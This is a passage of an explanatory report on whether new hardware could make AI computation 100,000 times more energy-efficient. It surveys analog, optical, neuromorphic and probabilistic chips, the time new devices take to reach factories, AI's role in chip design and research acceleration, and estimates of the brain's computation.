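The best slowdown is the square root of the ratio of power cost to hardware cost. Running 1,000 times slower would be best only if the power for an operation cost a million times as much as the hardware.

Reversible logic is the only candidate here with no known physical limit that rules out a 100,000-fold energy gain. By the slow-charging formula, that gain requires a ramp 200,000 times as long as RC. If RC is one picosecond and each cycle takes four ramps, the chip runs at 1.25 million cycles a second. Matching an H100's throughput would take about 1,500 such chips, each with roughly twice as many devices as the H100, even if they had no leakage or other losses. At current manufacturing costs, the extra silicon would cost far more than the electricity saved.

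## Could analog, optical, brain-like or probabilistic chips do the same work for far less energy?

Digital chips use energy to make every result exact. Neural networks often work just as well when their arithmetic is slightly wrong, so engineers have built chips that multiply with electric currents or light, or that compute with random noise. Brain-like chips save energy by working only when a signal arrives. So far, measured savings on realistic AI tasks are small or absent. Claims of 1,000-fold or more mostly come from simulations, single steps of a larger calculation, or comparisons with nearly idle processors.

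### Why neural networks tolerate error

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If each product has a small, independent error, the errors partly cancel. With 500 inputs, the total error is typically about 22 times (the square root of 500) the error of one product, not 500 times. Many errors don't change the answer. A network that scores a picture 9.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog" still chooses "cat" if both scores are off by 0.5. Developers can also include the chip's errors in training, so that the network learns weights that work despite them.

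This tolerance has limits. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model with 370 million parameters, most of them limited to three values. With 16-bit signals between its layers, the model did as well as the original on six language tests. With 8-bit signals, its average score was 2.9% lower, and adjusting one small constant to suit the chip increased the drop to 10.7%.

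Low precision matters because analog circuits pay heavily for exactness. Suppose a circuit represents a number as a voltage between 0 and V on a capacitor C. Heat makes that voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C). To represent *b* bits, the circuit has to distinguish 2^*b* levels, so the gap between levels, V/2^*b*, must be at least as large as the fluctuation. Rearranging gives the minimum energy:

CV² ≥ 4^*b* × kT

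Each extra bit therefore takes four times as much energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 10^-18 joules for 4 bits, 3 × 10^-16 for 8 bits and 2 × 10^-11 for 16 bits. An H100 uses only 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation, so analog circuits would use more energy at that precision. At 4 or 8 bits, they could in principle use much less.

### Multiplying with currents

Analog in-memory chips store weights in a grid of memory cells and do the arithmetic there. *ROMER* (2026), a study of language models on such chips, describes the basic scheme:

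1. The conductance of each cell, the current it passes per volt, represents one weight.
2. The chip applies a voltage to each row to represent one input.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, which is the product.
4. The currents in each column flow into a shared wire and add up.

If two cells in a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microamperes per volt and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the column carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. Each column gives one output of a matrix multiplication, and the weights never move. To handle negative weights, the chip subtracts one column's current from another's.

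The rest of the model usually runs on digital circuits, so a converter has to turn each current into a number. One common type lets the current fill a small capacitor repeatedly and counts how many times it fills. Taller columns spread the energy of each conversion over more multiplications. But their sums cover a wider range, so they need a more precise converter, and the resistance of their longer wires distorts the currents.

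In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a chip from IBM and Micron that joins these circuits to flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones. They ran the matrix multiplications of an image-recognition network with 11 million weights on the chip and did everything else in software. The network correctly classified 95.96% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. On the harder CIFAR-100, it classified 76.57% correctly, compared with 79.8% in software.

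The chip did 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and errors similar to those from 3-bit weights. That is about 1.5 times the H100's 8-bit efficiency and half of Rubin's, even though the figure counts only the energy used by the grid and its surrounding circuits. A product could do better, since the prototype uses an old 14-nanometer process for its logic and includes circuits needed only for testing. But the most efficient chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison of recent in-memory chips is digital, and does 63 trillion operations per joule, excluding the energy for reloading its weights.

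The flash chip's main advance is capacity. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), earlier programmable chips of this kind held fewer than 100 million weights, while a leading model has about a trillion. The flash design fits about 5 million weights per square millimeter, so a trillion would take about 250 dies of 800 square millimeters. At the B200's $450 per die, these would cost about $110,000, though dies made with an older process should be cheaper. High-bandwidth memory for a trillion 4-bit weights costs about $7,500 at $15 per gigabyte, but it does no arithmetic.

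How much energy an analog chip saves depends on how many users share the digital chip it replaces. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that a proposed analog design would use 0.3 millijoules per token for a model with 7 billion weights, not counting conversion between analog and digital signals. A digital chip serving one user needs about 170 millijoules per token, over 500 times as much, just to read those weights at 8 bits from high-bandwidth memory. If hundreds of users shared each read, Rubin could run at its full 8-bit speed and use only 1.4 to 1.8 millijoules per token. That is five or six times the analog figure, and including the converters' energy would narrow the gap further.

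Attention, the step in which a language model compares a new token with earlier ones, needs a different memory. Its key-value cache changes with every token, and flash is too slow to write and wears out. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) proposes grids that store the cache as charge on capacitors. The grids pass results to one another as pulses of varying length, which avoids most of the conversion between analog and digital signals. In simulations, attention took up to 100,000 times less energy than on GPUs. A review that Manea co-wrote, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), puts the saving at up to 10,000-fold.

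Leroux and colleagues simulated their hardware running GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, was 1,757 when they first transferred its weights to the simulated imperfect cells. Rescaling the signals reduced the perplexity to 21, and further training made the model about as good as the original.

The saving applies only to attention. In the smallest GPT-2, attention over 1,024 tokens accounts for about 18% of the multiplications in each layer. If energy use followed the same split, eliminating the energy used by attention would reduce the model's total by a factor of only about 1.2. Attention's share would be larger for an AI agent with a very long context.

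### What a 1,000-fold saving is worth

Suppose a computer uses 100 joules for a task, 50 of them for multiplication. A device that multiplies with 1/1,000 of the energy cuts those 50 joules to 0.05. The whole task then takes 50.05 joules, so the computer's energy efficiency improves by slightly less than a factor of two.

In general, if a device makes a share *p* of the energy *s* times smaller, the system's gain is:

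F = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

| Share of energy the device affects | System gain from a 1,000-fold saving | System gain from a 100,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 990 |

A whole system can gain 100,000-fold only if everything a new device leaves unchanged accounts for less than a hundred-thousandth of the original energy. A new accelerator couldn't achieve that gain alone, because accelerators take only 41% of a data center's peak power. The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* warns that converters and calibration can cancel the savings of analog chips. If only part of a model fits on the analog hardware, the digital part may still use most of the energy.

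### Multiplying with light

An optical chip can multiply with an interferometer, which splits a beam of light in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The halves reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive exactly out of step. The output is the input power times cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay as an angle, so a delay of 90 degrees multiplies the input by 0.5. A detector can then add up the light from several beams.

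Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both keep changing, which is hard for chips designed around fixed weights. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an interferometer that encodes both sets as delays. The researchers tested it on image classification, medical images and a transformer that generates content.

Passing light through an interferometer takes very little energy, but the equipment around it uses a lot. A laser turns only part of its electricity into light, and some of that light is lost on the chip. Each input needs a circuit to set the light, and each output needs a detector and a converter. The energy used by these circuits rises exponentially with the number of bits, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

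The best-documented large processor shows the effect of these overheads. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review, describes this processor, by Ahmed and colleagues, which has four optical cores, each a grid of 128 by 128. It does 65.5 trillion operations a second and draws 78 watts of electrical power. That is 0.84 trillion operations per joule, fewer than the H100 does at 16 bits. A table in the review mistakenly gives the speed as the efficiency, which makes the processor look 78 times more efficient than it is. The processor ran real networks, classifying 86.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and scoring 83.2% on judging film reviews with BERT-tiny, a very small language model.

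Optical components are also large, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. The four cores hold 65,536 weights at a time. Running a model with 100 billion weights would mean reloading the cores about 1.5 million times for each pass, so most of the memory traffic would remain. Another prototype, described in *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025), is faster, but it recognized handwritten digits with 92.14% accuracy, while small digital networks exceed 99% on the same test.

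### Computing with spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. An artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, and sends out its own spike when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that receives no spikes does almost no computation. Each core also stores its weights in memory next to its circuits.

Event-driven operation saves the most energy when little is happening, such as when a camera watches an empty road. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* notes that the advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent, because routing them takes more energy. Neuromorphic chips have rated efficiencies close to those of ordinary accelerators. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives about 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, a rival chip, while Rubin does 8 to 10 trillion at 8 bits.

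The language model that Abreu and colleagues adapted is one of the most relevant tests. They ran one block of it on Loihi 2 and estimated from preliminary measurements that the whole model would use 405 millijoules per token when writing text. Transformers of similar size used roughly two to three times as much, about 720 to 1,200 millijoules, on a small Nvidia processor meant for devices such as robots. Some of the difference is because the transformers used 16-bit numbers.

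Whether Loihi 2 uses less energy than an H100 depends on how many tokens the H100 processes at once. When writing one token at a time for one user, the H100 used about 10,000 millijoules per token to run the same model, about 24 times as much as Loihi 2. When reading a text of 16,000 tokens, many of them at once, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, about a quarter of Loihi 2's 3.7. Serving many users at once would also narrow Loihi 2's advantage in writing.

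The model performed poorly, averaging 39.6% on the six tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen2-500M, a somewhat larger model. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, data centers are unlikely to use neuromorphic chips alongside GPUs soon, partly because the chips lack the necessary software and can't serve many users at once. The chips are better suited to robots and sensors.

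### Using noise to draw samples

Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic chips, use electrical noise that other chips try to suppress. Their basic circuit is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which switches randomly between two states, +1 and −1. An input voltage sets how often it is in each state. In a grid of p-bits, each one's odds depend on its neighbors:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

Here *a* is a fixed bias plus the sum of the neighbors' states, each multiplied by a weight. After many rounds of updates, the grid produces some patterns more often than others. Training adjusts the weights until the common patterns resemble, for example, pictures of shoes.

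This suits tasks that consist mainly of random sampling, but most AI models do little of it. A language model makes one random choice per token, after billions of multiplications. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, combine a neural network with sampling. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) explains that p-bits speed up only the sampling. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a noisy physical system that would also do the network's part, but demonstrates it only in a digital simulation.

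The startup Extropic has made the best-known claim. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, estimated that its design could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The design removes noise in up to eight steps, each using a grid of 4,900 p-bits for 250 rounds. At about 2 × 10^-15 joules per update, one image takes:

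8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 × 10^-15 ≈ 2 × 10^-8 joules

The images are tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing. The researchers measured a working random-bit circuit, but they simulated the full machine and estimated the energy of its other parts. They estimated the GPU's energy use by dividing the number of operations by its rated efficiency, which favors the GPU. For the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to add an ordinary neural network to translate between pictures and p-bits. The estimated saving fell to about tenfold because that network used most of the energy.

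Extropic's next chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits and draws less than a watt, according to the company's *From One to One Billion* (2026), which promises early access in 2027. *Z1T* (2026), also from Extropic, projects how much energy Z1 would use to run a small language model designed for it. The p-bits would use 8.74 nanojoules per token, 4,680 times less than an H100 running at 10% of its peak speed. The model also needs an ordinary programmable chip, which would use another 286 nanojoules per token and reduce the whole system's advantage to 139-fold. Against an H100 at full speed, the system's advantage would be 14-fold.

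Those figures exclude the energy used to move data between the two chips and, for both systems, the final step of scoring every possible next token. Including that scoring step would raise the Z1 system's total from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules, more than three times what the H100 uses without it. The H100 also runs a dense version of the model with 11.55 million weights, while each output in the Z1 version uses only four inputs. Extropic didn't count how many Z1 chips the model would need, so the hardware cost is unknown.

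*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports smaller measured savings on a large probabilistic machine, which used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU on an optimization problem. An earlier machine used less than 2% of the GPU's energy, but on a problem a twentieth of the size. Theory doesn't yet settle how much energy such machines could save. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives general limits linking energy, speed and error, but notes that there is still no full theory of the resources required.

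### The largest claims, compared

Two further claims of about 1,000-fold energy savings come from neuromorphic and oscillator-based computing. *All On-Board* (2026) measured a saving of over 1,000-fold on the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 for learning to balance a simulated pole on a cart. The task is so small that an ordinary processor spends most of its energy staying on. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, 2026) reports engineers' claim that a new kind of image generator could use a thousandth of the energy of existing methods based on Stable Diffusion.

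| Claimed saving | Task | Compared with | Evidence | Saving with more of the work counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000-fold (Leroux and colleagues) | Attention in GPT-2 | GPUs | Simulated | About 1.2-fold, if energy follows multiplications |
| 10,000-fold (Jelinčič and colleagues) | Tiny black-and-white images | A GPU's rated efficiency | One measured circuit, the rest simulated | About 10-fold on color images |
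| 4,680-fold (Extropic) | Some layers of a small language model | H100 at 10% of peak | Projected | 14- to 139-fold, without the final step |
| Over 1,000-fold (*All On-Board*) | Balancing a pole | Ordinary processor | Measured | – |
| 1,000-fold (Shepherd) | Generating images | Methods based on Stable Diffusion | Engineers' claim | – |

GPT-2 is the only widely used language model in the table, and its result is for one step in a simulation. *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Extropic's chief executive, Guillaume Verdon, describes the practical gains more cautiously, as about 100-fold for niche applications and up to 10,000-fold in specific instances.

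Some of these chips need new kinds of models. *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, from Extropic's rival Normal Computing, objects that p-bits require users to train new models instead of running the ones they have. The new models also have to be as good. In Extropic's own experiments, models with few connections learned less from each training operation than densely connected ones. Extropic argues that this is more than offset because each operation uses less energy, but it has tested the idea only on models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

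## How soon could new hardware arrive, and could AI speed it up?

Major changes to the silicon transistor have taken 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to volume production. At that pace, few devices invented from now on would matter by 2043. AI is already helping people design chips and write software for them faster, but it has much less effect on experiments and factories.

### From first prototype to volume production

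Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected dates for six improvements that reached factories in the past twenty years or so.

| Improvement | What it does | First prototype | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Stretches the crystal so that electrons move faster | 1991 | 2003 | 12 |
| Immersion lithography | Puts water under the lens to print finer lines | 1989 | 2007 | 18 |
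| Three-dimensional transistors | Wrap the gate around three sides of the channel | 1987 | 2011 | 24 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Prints with light of a much shorter wavelength | Early 1990s (first large investments) | 2020 | 25 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Surround the channel with the gate | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Hafnium oxide insulators | Reduce leakage through the gate | 1967 | 2007 | 40 |

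They admit that these were the first six that came to mind. The starting dates are also debatable. ASML built its first extreme-ultraviolet prototype in 2006, and a Berkeley group made the direct ancestor of the modern three-dimensional transistor in 1998. Counting from those dates gives 14 years for extreme-ultraviolet lithography and 13 for the transistor, and lowers the median for the six from about 25 years to 16.

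Some of the 40-year delay was also because chipmakers had little reason to adopt hafnium oxide until the older insulator became so thin that it leaked badly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention one faster case, a new type of magnetic head for disk drives that took about five years, but that change only replaced one set of materials with another.

Other features of the list make it too optimistic as a guide to how soon a new kind of switch could reach production. All six changes improved the silicon transistor or the way factories make it, and none replaced it. All six also succeeded, while many laboratory devices never reach a factory. A lag of 16 to 25 years would put the carbon-nanotube processor of 2019 into production between 2035 and 2044, but only if nanotubes prove worth producing.

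### The ladder argument

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare the development of a technology to climbing a ladder. Silicon transistors started at the bottom in the 1960s, when customers bought expensive, unreliable ones because they had few alternatives. Sales of each generation paid for the next. A competing technology can't climb the same way, because nobody needs a transistor that is worse than a silicon one and costs more. Investors would have to fund it until it caught up, with no customers to help pay for the work or show what needed fixing.

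Silicon chipmakers could also respond by cutting prices. Nvidia could sell a B200 for less than a fifth of its current price and still cover the production cost.

A challenger might get around this by starting in a different market. Processors based on designs from the British company Arm spread through phones before they competed in laptops. Magnetic memory already has paying customers, so it could follow a similar path. For AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the most likely route is a single line of specialized chips that fits into existing data centers, because the rest of the industry wouldn't have to switch.

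They estimated the chance of a replacement at global scale by 2043 in three steps:

1. There is a 20% chance that by about 2035 someone invents a device that factories can mass-produce and that beats the transistor on both cost and energy per operation.
2. If so, there is a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, which they consider the least that could displace silicon quickly.
3. If it is, there is a 30% chance that the industry can scale it up within 5 to 15 years.

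The product is 0.3%, which they give as less than 1%. The second step lowers the estimate most, since the chance would be 6% without it. A device three times better might well find buyers, particularly where power is scarce. But it would supply only half an order of magnitude of the five in the 100,000-fold target, so relaxing the requirement makes a new device more likely without making the target much easier to reach.

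### AI in chip design

AI already helps more with design than with any other part of chipmaking. By September 2026, the design-software companies Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offered AI agents for chip design (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). Google has used machine learning since 2020 to arrange blocks of circuits on its TPUs, though other researchers dispute how much better these layouts are than those from ordinary tools.

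The most detailed recent claims concern Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI says that AI improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fit on the chip. It also says AI helped the team go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had accelerated "parts of" the process, and also credited the speed to its partner Broadcom's expertise and to close work between hardware and software engineers. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast.

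OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as on Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, based on the chips' rated power. It didn't estimate how much of that gain came from AI-assisted design. It also left Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, out of the comparison.

The evidence is clearer for kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a chip. On selected parts of one language model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. With AI's help, the team got three models that weren't in its original plan running well on the new chip within two months. This weakens one part of the ladder argument, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a new kind of computer to need years of work on compilers and other software. But Jalapeño is an ordinary digital chip, and an analog or probabilistic one could be much harder to program.

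Faster design doesn't shorten the steps that follow it. If design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip began in mid-2024 and tape-out followed about 16 months later, over a year will separate tape-out from the first deployment, planned for the end of 2026. OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems by then and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

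AI agents also can't yet design chips reliably by themselves. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 tasks that ran from a written specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the final digital designs and 35% of the analog ones met all the requirements. The agents often failed to foresee how a choice at one stage would affect a later one, or lost a working design while trying to improve it. Successful runs did produce substantial gains, so the agents may be more useful as tools for engineers who can check their work than as replacements for them.

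### Three feedback loops

If AI improves the chips it runs on, those chips could support more AI research, which could improve chips further. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a Forethought paper, divides this process into three feedback loops with different delays.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself |
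|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, manufacturing processes and factory machines | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build and run factories | Years to build factories | About 80% |

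The probabilities assume that AI has fully automated the work in each loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Progress in a loop accelerates if doubling its research or equipment more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then takes less time. Robots that can build all their own factories and equipment meet that condition almost automatically, since twice as many robots can build twice as much and also get better at building. That is why the robot loop has the highest probability, even though it has the longest delay.

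Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can record their own researchers' work to use as training data, and a computer can test the results. Chip engineers work at other companies, learn much of their craft from experienced colleagues, and have to test many ideas on physical equipment.

The delay of "many months" for chip technology fits a new design made by an existing process, but not a new kind of transistor, for which the shortest lag in the 2023 list was 12 years. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but making as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's AI revenue has doubled. Forethought estimates that chips of the current kind can improve by about two more orders of magnitude and that only a different technology could supply the next four, so the loop would run faster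 with new designs but produce a smaller total gain.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The best measurement of AI speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data on models, computing and staffing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

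The size of the speedup is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

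Doubling the pace of progress probably takes far more than twice the research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor has to increase by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
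3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

This acceleration concerns software much more than hardware. A researcher can test a new algorithm on existing computers, often in hours or days, and then copy it to every machine the company has. METR measured improvement in models rather than chips, so its finding is good evidence that AI could soon need less computation for a given job, but weak evidence that each operation will get cheaper sooner.

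### The rising research cost of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace has taken more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of more than thirty chipmakers and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. Their most conservative measure gives an eightfold increase by 2014.

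Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the comparison is unfair, because a doubling today adds tens of millions of times as much density as one in 1970 did. That may explain why doublings got harder. But the 100,000-fold target is a ratio, so the rising cost of each doubling is the relevant measure.

The same history can look encouraging if AI makes research labor cheap. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. This ratio is close to the one Davidson and colleagues use for computing speed per dollar. If it held, density would grow with the fifth power of research effort, so a lasting tenfold increase in effort would eventually raise density by a further factor of 100,000.

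A flat chip can't hold transistors 100,000 times as densely. TSMC's A14 transistors will be about 50 nanometers apart, and that increase would put them 0.16 nanometers apart, less than the width of an atom. Each doubling of research effort also brings far fewer doublings of density than it used to. Logic density is rising by only about 11% a year from 2020 to 2028, so if research effort is still growing at its historical 6.8% a year, each doubling of effort now brings only about 1.5 doublings of density.

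Thinking is also only part of research effort, since the spending that Bloom and colleagues counted includes equipment and materials. The right-hand column of the next table uses Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, so multiplying labor alone by ten multiplies effort by only 3.2.

| Doublings of density per doubling of effort | Eventual extra gain if all research effort rises tenfold | If only research labor rises tenfold |
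|---|---|---|
| 5 (1971 to 2014) | 100,000-fold | About 300-fold |
| 1.5 (rough current ratio) | About 30-fold | About 6-fold |

The lower right figure is probably the most realistic, and even that gain would take decades to achieve in full. It also covers only density, and higher density lowers the cost per transistor only if wafer prices rise more slowly than density does.

### What faster thinking can't easily shorten

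AI can simulate a new transistor, choose materials to test and find the cause of a defect, all without handling a wafer, but the remaining steps depend on machines and time.

**Making wafers.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that making a chip from start to finish takes months. If each run takes three months and each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten rounds take two and a half years, however quickly AI analyzes the results. Engineers can test more variations at once or carry out only part of the process, and better simulations could reduce the number of rounds. AI may well save years this way, but it can't shorten a full run from several months to a few hours.

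**Reliability testing.** A data center needs chips that last for years, and engineers can't wait that long to find out whether they will. They heat chips to make them age faster. Many kinds of damage occur when atoms cross an energy barrier of height E, so the speedup is:

e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

Here the temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical barrier of 1.12 × 10^-19 joules, a chip that normally runs at 55°C ages about 77 times as fast at 125°C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then simulates nearly nine years of use. But engineers have to know the barrier first, and a new material may fail in ways they haven't seen. They need longer tests at several temperatures to measure the barrier and find any new kinds of failure, and if a chip fails, they may have to make new wafers.

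A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and its suppliers may have to expand first. Robots could speed this up, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip production only after the other work that improves AI, partly because robotics has progressed slowly.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow 5 to 15 years for scaling up a new device. Even if scaling up took only five years, the device would have to be ready for factories by 2038 to be in use worldwide by 2043. With median lags of 16 to 25 years from first prototype to factory readiness, the prototype would have to have been built by 2022 at the shorter lag, or by 2013 at the longer. If AI halved those lags, a prototype built as late as 2026 to 2030 could still be in time.

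## How much computation does human-level work need, and how fast is the need falling?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected most of the 100,000-fold gain to come from AI that needs less computation than a human brain, rather than from better hardware. They estimated the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. A leading AI model of 2026 probably uses at least 10,000 times less computation than that. Such models can do much of the work people do on computers, though not reliably enough to replace an employee. The computation needed for an ability that AI already has is falling roughly 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

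### Building the brain figure

A neuron is a brain cell that fires, or sends out an electrical pulse, when its inputs are strong enough. It passes signals to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith each wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computation this amounts to. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from those reports and built their own figure in three steps:

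1. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about once a second on average. Counting one operation per signal gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra often used 10^16 to leave a margin.
2. Real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In a 2021 study, a neural network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the activity of a single cell of the commonest type in the human brain. This multiplies the estimate by 1,000.
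3. A neuron also computes when it stays silent, because it has to "decide" whether to fire. It can fire about 100 times a second, which multiplies the estimate by another 100.

The product is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating how much computation it would take to match the brain, including counting the work of neurons, looking at programs that do the same job as a known part of the brain, and working back from the brain's energy use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read his results as a range from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s and put their own estimate near the top. But Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

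Both multipliers look too large. Cotra's count already gives each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons about 10,000 synapses, and treats each synapse as one weight. The network that imitated a neuron had hundreds of thousands of weights, which is tens of times as many, not 1,000 times. It may use each weight several times per prediction, so the true factor could be higher. The hundredfold step counts every synapse 100 times a second, even though most carry no signal at any moment. Synapses without a signal add nothing to a neuron's total input, and brain-like chips save energy by skipping them. Each neuron must also update its own state, but 10^11 neurons doing this 100 times a second, with 100 operations each time, would only double the original 10^15.

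Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only stored a number. But a synapse also needs proteins to grow, repair itself, manage its energy supply and change as the brain learns.

### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

Simulating a device can take far more computation than doing the device's job. Suppose someone simulated an H100 by updating a model of each transistor in every clock cycle, at 100 operations per update. With 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion cycles a second, the simulation would need about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is 15 million times the 10^15 useful FLOP/s the chip delivers. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for thinking, so the computation needed to reproduce all of it is at best an upper limit on what thinking requires.

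Existing AI shows that the estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the human brain is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Divided among 10^11 neurons, the estimate gives each one 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s. A language model that runs at 10^13 FLOP/s would then be equivalent to between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, yet it can write software, and a fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. Similarly, programs that match people at many visual tasks use a tiny fraction of the computation this estimate assigns to the visual part of the brain.

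Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated part of this objection. They said AI need not resemble a brain any more than an airplane resembles a bird, and that the brain was only the best available starting point. But they spread their guesses roughly evenly above and below the brain estimate. If they had started from 10^15, affordable hardware could have met far more of their guesses.

The brain's energy use also casts doubt on the high figure. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^21 FLOP/s each operation would use 2 × 10^-20 joules. At body temperature, that is enough energy to erase about seven bits, while Forethought's minimum for an 8-bit operation is about ten bits. At 10^20 FLOP/s, each operation would have enough energy to erase about 67 bits. The brain could perform that many operations only if it worked close to the Landauer limit. This suggests that the figure measures the cost of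 simulating the brain, which can take more operations than the brain itself performs.

People disagree about whether the brain is close to its physical limits. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that it is. He estimated that the brain performs relatively few operations and that each requires a lot of energy at minimum, much of it to send signals along the brain's wiring. Critics replied that his minimum for wires was too high, since real cables can carry a bit over a long distance with less energy. The dispute matters little for the cost of AI. The brain uses about twenty watts, which would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour at data-center electricity prices, so a computer that only matched the brain's efficiency would already be very cheap to power.

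### Training on a lifetime of experience

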